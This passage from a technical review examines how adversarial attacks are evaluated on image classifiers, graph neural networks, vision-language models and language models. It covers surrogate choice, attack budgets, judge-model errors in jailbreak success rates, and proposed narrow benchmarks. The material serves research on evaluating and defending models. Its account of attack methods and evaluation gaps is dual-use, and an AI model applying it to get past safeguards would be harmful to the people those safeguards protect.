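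These tests were easier for the attacker than the tests between classifiers, because every system used the same ResNet-50 after its purifier. Some of the successes may also be images that the system would have misclassified without an attack, since clean accuracy with the purifiers was between 87.0% and 97.8%. Neither problem explains the tenfold difference on DiffPure, where the clean error was 4.8% and all three surrogates used the same classifier as the target.

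### Adversarially trained surrogates

Most benchmarks of transfer attacks use only ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues tested whether this makes defended models look safer than they are. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, including the surrogates, at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, and took the defended models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added to the error rate on average. The defended surrogate in each case was the one with the median robust accuracy.

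| Dataset and surrogate | Ordinary targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogate | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary surrogate | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks did better when the surrogate matched the target. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate produced an error rate of 16.89%, and the best from a defended surrogate produced 29.47%. Testing with only ordinary surrogates would therefore have understated the error rate by 12.58 percentage points.

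For ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues give a figure of 4.22 points. This is slightly less than the 4.40-point difference between the best error rates because it comes from a game-theoretic calculation in which the defender sometimes uses an ordinary model, making it harder for the attacker to choose a surrogate. Keeping the defender's choice secret helps very little, since for any single attack, revealing whether the model was defended worsened the defender's result by at most 1.04 points.

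Even the best of these transfer attacks is much weaker than a white-box attack. It left the defended CIFAR-10 models with an average accuracy of 70.5%, whereas the RobustBench models that Bunzel collected average 53.4% robust accuracy on that dataset.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better when they are made on a more robust surrogate. They chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and found correlations between robustness and transfer of between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness matters little, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

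Examples made with the LGV attack on the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate caused an error rate of 95.5% in ordinary models, while the other eight attacks all stayed below 33%. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, which may undo the adversarial training. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon note in *Going Further* that stopping a surrogate's training early also makes its examples transfer substantially better.

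Awad and colleagues found an even larger advantage for adversarially trained surrogates. They made adversarial examples on four small architectures with MIG at 16/255 and tested them on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images. The first row is the average of the clean accuracies they give for each model.

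| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues call the 13.2% their most striking result and say that attacks transfer best between adversarially trained models. Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the targets' different clean accuracies. Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points on both kinds of target (51.7 and 51.2), but that loss was 66% of clean accuracy for ordinary targets and 80% for adversarially trained ones.

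These models were also much less robust than those Fenaux and colleagues used. Awad and colleagues trained them at 2/255 and made adversarial examples with eight times that budget. Even at 5/255, direct PGD left them with at most 13% accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about strongly robust models at the usual ImageNet budget.

Awad and colleagues tried to explain the transfer by looking at which pixels most influenced how a network classified a photograph of an ostrich. An adversarially trained DenseNet relied more on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. If robust models all depend on an object's shape, a perturbation that disguises the shape should fool many of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images aren't enough to establish the cause.

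For ordinary targets, Fenaux and colleagues found ordinary surrogates far better than adversarially trained ones, while Awad and colleagues found them slightly worse. The larger budget is one possible reason for the difference, since the robust Swin-B in *Shared Vulnerabilities* also transferred very well to ordinary models at 16/255. For adversarially trained targets, both studies found adversarially trained surrogates better.

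### Errors in both directions

A single transfer result can overstate an attack's effect and also understate the threat. Fenaux and colleagues tested an attack called VNI-FGSM on defended CIFAR-10 models. With an ordinary surrogate, the attack gave these models an error rate of 15.68%. They already misclassified 12.28% of the images without the attack, so it added only 3.40 percentage points, and calling 15.68% its success rate would overstate its effect more than fourfold. With a defended surrogate, the same attack added 17.19 points, about five times as many, so a test with only the ordinary surrogate would understate the threat.

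The stricter controls can also make transfer look rarer than it is. Images that every model classifies correctly tend to be easier, and a perturbation may be less likely to fool a model on them than on the other images it gets right. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 5,000 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly. To estimate how often an attacker would succeed against one target, the tester should use all the images that the target classifies correctly.

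The right surrogates also depend on the purpose of the test. To compare two attacks, a tester should make the examples on the same surrogate with the same number of gradient computations. To estimate the threat to a model, the tester should try several surrogates, including some with the same kind of defence, and count an image as broken if any of the resulting examples fools the target. This assumes the attacker can submit several versions of each image. If the attacker has only one attempt, the tester should choose the surrogate in advance, using other models as practice targets, and report the success rate for that surrogate alone.

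## Tests on graphs, vision-language models and language models

A test of an image classifier limits the norm of the attack's pixel changes and checks each answer against one correct class. On a graph, the limit is on how many connections the attack can change. The pixel limit also works for the image given to a vision-language model, but the model answers in words, and several answers may be right. Tests of language models usually have no agreed limit on changes to the input and no fixed definition of a wrong answer.

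### Graphs: a budget of edge changes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the citation network Cora, the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations, and each paper has features that record which words it contains. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a paper's subject from the features of that paper and its neighbours, the papers it shares an edge with.

The attacker's budget Δ is the number of edges the attack may add or remove, much like an ℓ0 budget for an image.

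The same Δ matters more for some nodes than for others. Suppose a simple GNN averages the scores of a node's neighbours and classifies the node correctly if the average is positive. If a node has three neighbours with an average score of 0.4, one new edge to a node with a score of −1.6 lowers the average to −0.1 and makes the classification wrong. If it has 30 neighbours with the same average, that edge lowers the average only to 0.34, and the attacker needs eight such edges to cause an error.

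A tester can run an exact test when the budget is very small. A Cora paper can gain or lose an edge to any of 2,707 others, so at Δ = 1 the tester can try every change to the target's own edges. At Δ = 5 there are about 10^15 combinations, which is too many to try, so the tester needs an attack. Many graph attacks treat each possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, compute the gradient, and change the edges with the largest predicted effect.

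### A benchmark of graph attacks

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compares six published attacks and a simple baseline on six graphs, in about 453,000 training runs. The attacker knows the training data but not the target's parameters, so the published attacks are mostly designed on a surrogate model and then applied to the target. Evasion attacks alter the graph after training, while poisoning attacks alter it beforehand so that the network learns from the altered graph. The researchers tuned each target network on clean data and ran each test three times on each of five random splits of the nodes.

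Ngo and colleagues also changed which nodes to attack. Many earlier papers followed Nettack, an influential early attack, and used ten nodes that the network classifies confidently, ten that it only just gets right, and 20 random ones. This selection contains few nodes with many neighbours. Ngo and colleagues used 50 nodes, including the ten with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Attacks on the nodes with the most neighbours succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. Neither selection is a random sample, so the average success rate is not an estimate for the whole graph.

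The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients and no surrogate. It picks nodes by their features and number of neighbours, then changes edges to those nodes, so it isn't purely random. The table shows success rates for evasion attacks that change one edge, counting only target nodes that the network had classified correctly. GCN is a standard undefended GNN, and GNNGuard is a defence that removes suspicious edges.

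| Graph | Target network | Baseline | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 29.6% | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| PubMed | GCN | 10.9% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Squirrel | GCN | 24.9% | 1.9% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

Without a defence, the baseline is clearly the weakest attack on Cora and PubMed. With the GNNGuard defence, it does about as well as the published attacks on Cora and better on PubMed, although these rates vary by several points between runs. Across 45 evasion tests on defended networks, the baseline had the highest success rate in 19, whereas each of seven equally good attacks would be expected to lead in about six.

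Ngo and colleagues say this calls into question how much the published attacks have gained. Another explanation is that those attacks chose their changes on undefended surrogates. Image attacks made on ordinary surrogates also did badly against defended targets, and a baseline without a surrogate cannot overfit to one. The benchmark leaves out attacks designed against each defence's mechanism, so GNNGuard's low rates are weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attack.

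The rankings also depend on the kind of graph. Connected nodes usually belong to the same class in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, but often don't in Squirrel and Chameleon. On undefended networks, Nettack's average rank fell from 1.64 out of seven on the first kind of graph to 5.48 on the second, while the baseline's rose from 6.27 to 2.33. The rankings depend on the target network too. PR-BCD, which uses a GCN as its surrogate, often beat Nettack when the target was also a GCN, but it did worse on other architectures.

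The attack budget also affects which graphs are more vulnerable. With one changed edge, attacks succeeded more often on Squirrel and Chameleon than on the three citation networks (34.0% against 27.8% on average). With five changed edges, they succeeded more often on the citation networks (52.2% against 46.9%).

On Chameleon, every attack had a 0% success rate against GNNGuard because the defence had removed every edge in the graph, so changing edges couldn't affect the network. The success rate counts only nodes that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't show any accuracy lost by discarding the edges. Tests on graphs therefore need to report clean accuracy as much as tests on images do.

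The check that a larger budget should never make an attack less successful also applies to graphs. On a graph of 169,343 papers, PR-BCD attacked a network called GraphSAGE and succeeded on 24.7% of the targets with two changed edges, but on 22.0% with three. An attacker may leave part of the budget unused, so the drop must come from random variation or missed adversarial examples. Only two of the published attacks could finish on this graph within the 120-hour limit.

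### Vision-language models: a pixel budget with answers in words

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that a language model can process together with a question. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs with answers from several people. The attack was untargeted white-box PGD on the image under an ℓ∞ budget, with the question left unchanged.

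| Budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues' comparison of Llama and LLaVA is weak evidence about Llama's architecture, because Llama wasn't working properly in their tests. Its clean accuracy was below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset, and the researchers suspect that their prompt format or image preparation caused the shortfall. They conclude that Llama may be the more robust model because it never lost more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA lost up to 36.0. But Llama's clean accuracy was much lower than LLaVA's, and at 8/255 it lost 23% of that accuracy, compared with 10% for LLaVA.

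The attack also fails two of the usual checks. Llama's accuracy rises when the budget grows from 8/255 to 128/255, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. At 255/255 the attacker can substitute any picture, yet LLaVA still answers half the questions correctly. It may answer some, such as the colour of a banana, from the wording alone, but the attacker should be able to change most answers. The attack took only five to 30 steps, depending on the budget.

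The scoring may have raised the results further, because an answer counts as correct if it contains, or is part of, any of the human answers. For example, "no" would count as correct if one person had written "snow".

A stronger attack gives a very different result. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B with several image encoders, on 500 images per dataset. The first attack ran APGD for 100 steps against one human answer. The stronger APGD-Ensemble attacks several human answers, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. Using several answers matters because an attack that only makes "sofa" less likely may push the model to "couch", which is still right.

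The table shows accuracy on VQA v2. CLIP is LLaVA's usual encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP are adversarially trained versions of CLIP, and AdvXL-H was adversarially trained on a much larger collection of images and text.

| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5% | 26.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 67.1% | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.1% | 36.1% | 21.8% |
| AdvXL-H | 65.8% | 35.3% | 30.3% |

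The three robust encoders look equally good when the attack targets one answer, but AdvXL-H leads by at least 8.5 points when the attack targets several. The undefended model's score falls to zero, as an undefended image classifier's would. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with its original encoder fails almost completely at 8/255. The 79.0% that Fox and colleagues measured for the larger LLaVA is therefore probably far too high, although the model sizes and scoring rules differ.

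Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to each image before passing it to the model restored much of the undefended model's accuracy, even when the attack averaged its gradients over the noise. They describe this as a defence against black-box attackers, but their attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and lacks only the exact details of the noise. They acknowledge that it doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

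### Language models: no agreed limit on the input

Many tests of language models measure how often an attacker can get a model to comply with harmful requests. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those studied in image classifiers. Defending classifiers against small pixel changes is still unsolved after a decade of work, and they warn that another decade of work on language models may bring no meaningful progress.

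The first difficulty in defining an attack on a language model is the budget, the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. An image attack needs this limit because changing the image too much can change the correct answer. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make a test of an image classifier pointless, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

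Without a perturbation budget, a tester can't draw a robustness-perturbation curve or compare two attacks at the same ε. It's also unclear which attacks should count as successful, because a model's harmful output may only repeat a passage supplied by the user and add nothing new.

### A judge that makes mistakes

Most tests use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether a paragraph is harmful, because a program can't check this as simply as it can check whether a classifier answered "cat".

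Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts, of which 10 truly succeed. The judge recognises all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the 90 failures as successes. It reports an average of 14.5 successes, which is 45% too many. The relative error is larger for a more robust model. If only one attempt truly succeeded, the same judge would report about six successes.

If f is the share of failures that the judge flags and m is the share of true successes that it misses, the true rate is

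(reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

Here that gives (0.145 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.10. The correction works only if f and m come from human labels on similar outputs, because a judge's errors vary with the attack. Suppose a second attack succeeds eight times in 100, but the judge marks 10% of its failures as successes. Its measured success rate is then about 17%, higher than the first attack's 14.5%, even though the second attack is weaker.

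Many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several answers to the same request, so repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 20 harmless answers produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

A judge that flags harmless answers as harmful can make a model look less robust than it is, so the measured robustness is no longer an upper bound on the true robustness.

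*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. In one comparison, an attack that draws many answers per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some requests.

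The comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out most plain refusals. A judge that is right on 99% of 900 refusals and 55% of 100 flagged answers would be 94.6% accurate overall. The flagged answers still matter most, because they determine the reported success rate. The correction for false alarms can't restore true successes that the first judge missed.

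Human labels also depend on how a study defines success. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attack as successful if the model complied, even if its instructions would not have worked. A study that counted only usable instructions would report fewer successes. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge often can't tell whether instructions are usable.

A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses everything. Tests therefore need to measure usefulness as well, the counterpart of clean accuracy, but there is no single test set for it. The success rate can also mislead when a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, because the filter may block exactly the answers the judge would flag and let through the harmful answers the judge misses.

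### Weak searches and changing models

An attacker can raise a colour value in an image slightly and see whether the loss rises, but can't change a word slightly, because there are no values between one word and another. The attacker can use the gradient to choose which word to replace, but the choice may be wrong because replacing a word is a large change. Rando and colleagues also blame the vast number of possible inputs, but that can't be the main obstacle, because PGD often succeeds on images despite a vast number of allowed changes.

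Testers can expose a bad image test by attacking an undefended model or by attacking with an unlimited budget, but both checks are less reliable when the search for adversarial examples is weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automatic attacks on language models often fail even without a limit on the text. A tester can't tell from such a failure whether the defence works or the attack is poor.

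Both position papers cite a 2024 study in which people found better attacks than programs did. Automatic attacks have since improved, including those that language-model agents designed in *Claudini*, so the gap may be smaller now.

Closed models add a further problem because companies can update them without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the company may have trained a more robust model, added a filter, or blocked that particular attack. An outsider can't tell which, and can't run a better attack on the March version.

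### Simpler tasks with measurable success

Schwinn and colleagues propose separating the search for a successful input from deciding what counts as harmful. Some datasets could cover one narrow behaviour, such as using slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harm in general. Researchers should also prefer open models, fixed versions and shared leaderboards.

Their most concrete suggestion is a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden input. The tester can check success without a judge by comparing the output with the key. The tester also knows that a successful input exists, so any failure is due to the attack, which an ordinary robustness test can't establish. The task needs careful design, though. If the model's output showed no sign of progress before the exact input, finding it would be like guessing a password, and the results would reveal little about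 other searches.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tasks may not represent real misuse. A deployed system may include filters and monitoring as well as a model, and an attacker can exploit any part of it. People have found important weaknesses by studying real systems directly. Narrow tests have also missed weaknesses in image research, where some defences that resisted norm-bounded attacks failed under simple colour changes.

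Schwinn and colleagues reply that narrow tasks should complement work on real systems, and that better search algorithms don't depend on agreeing on what counts as harmful. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that demonstrations of real vulnerabilities can be valuable without exact measurement, but that scientific work needs well-defined problems. They argue that if researchers can't solve the narrow problems, there is little hope of solving the broad ones.

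The reply is convincing for comparisons between attacks, because an algorithm that finds hidden inputs more efficiently may also be useful elsewhere. It is less convincing for claims about defences. Failing the narrow image test at least rules out a classifier, but a key-hiding model is a different model from the one a company deploys, so its failure doesn't rule out the deployed system. Researchers would still have to run the improved attack on that system and have people check a sample of the results.
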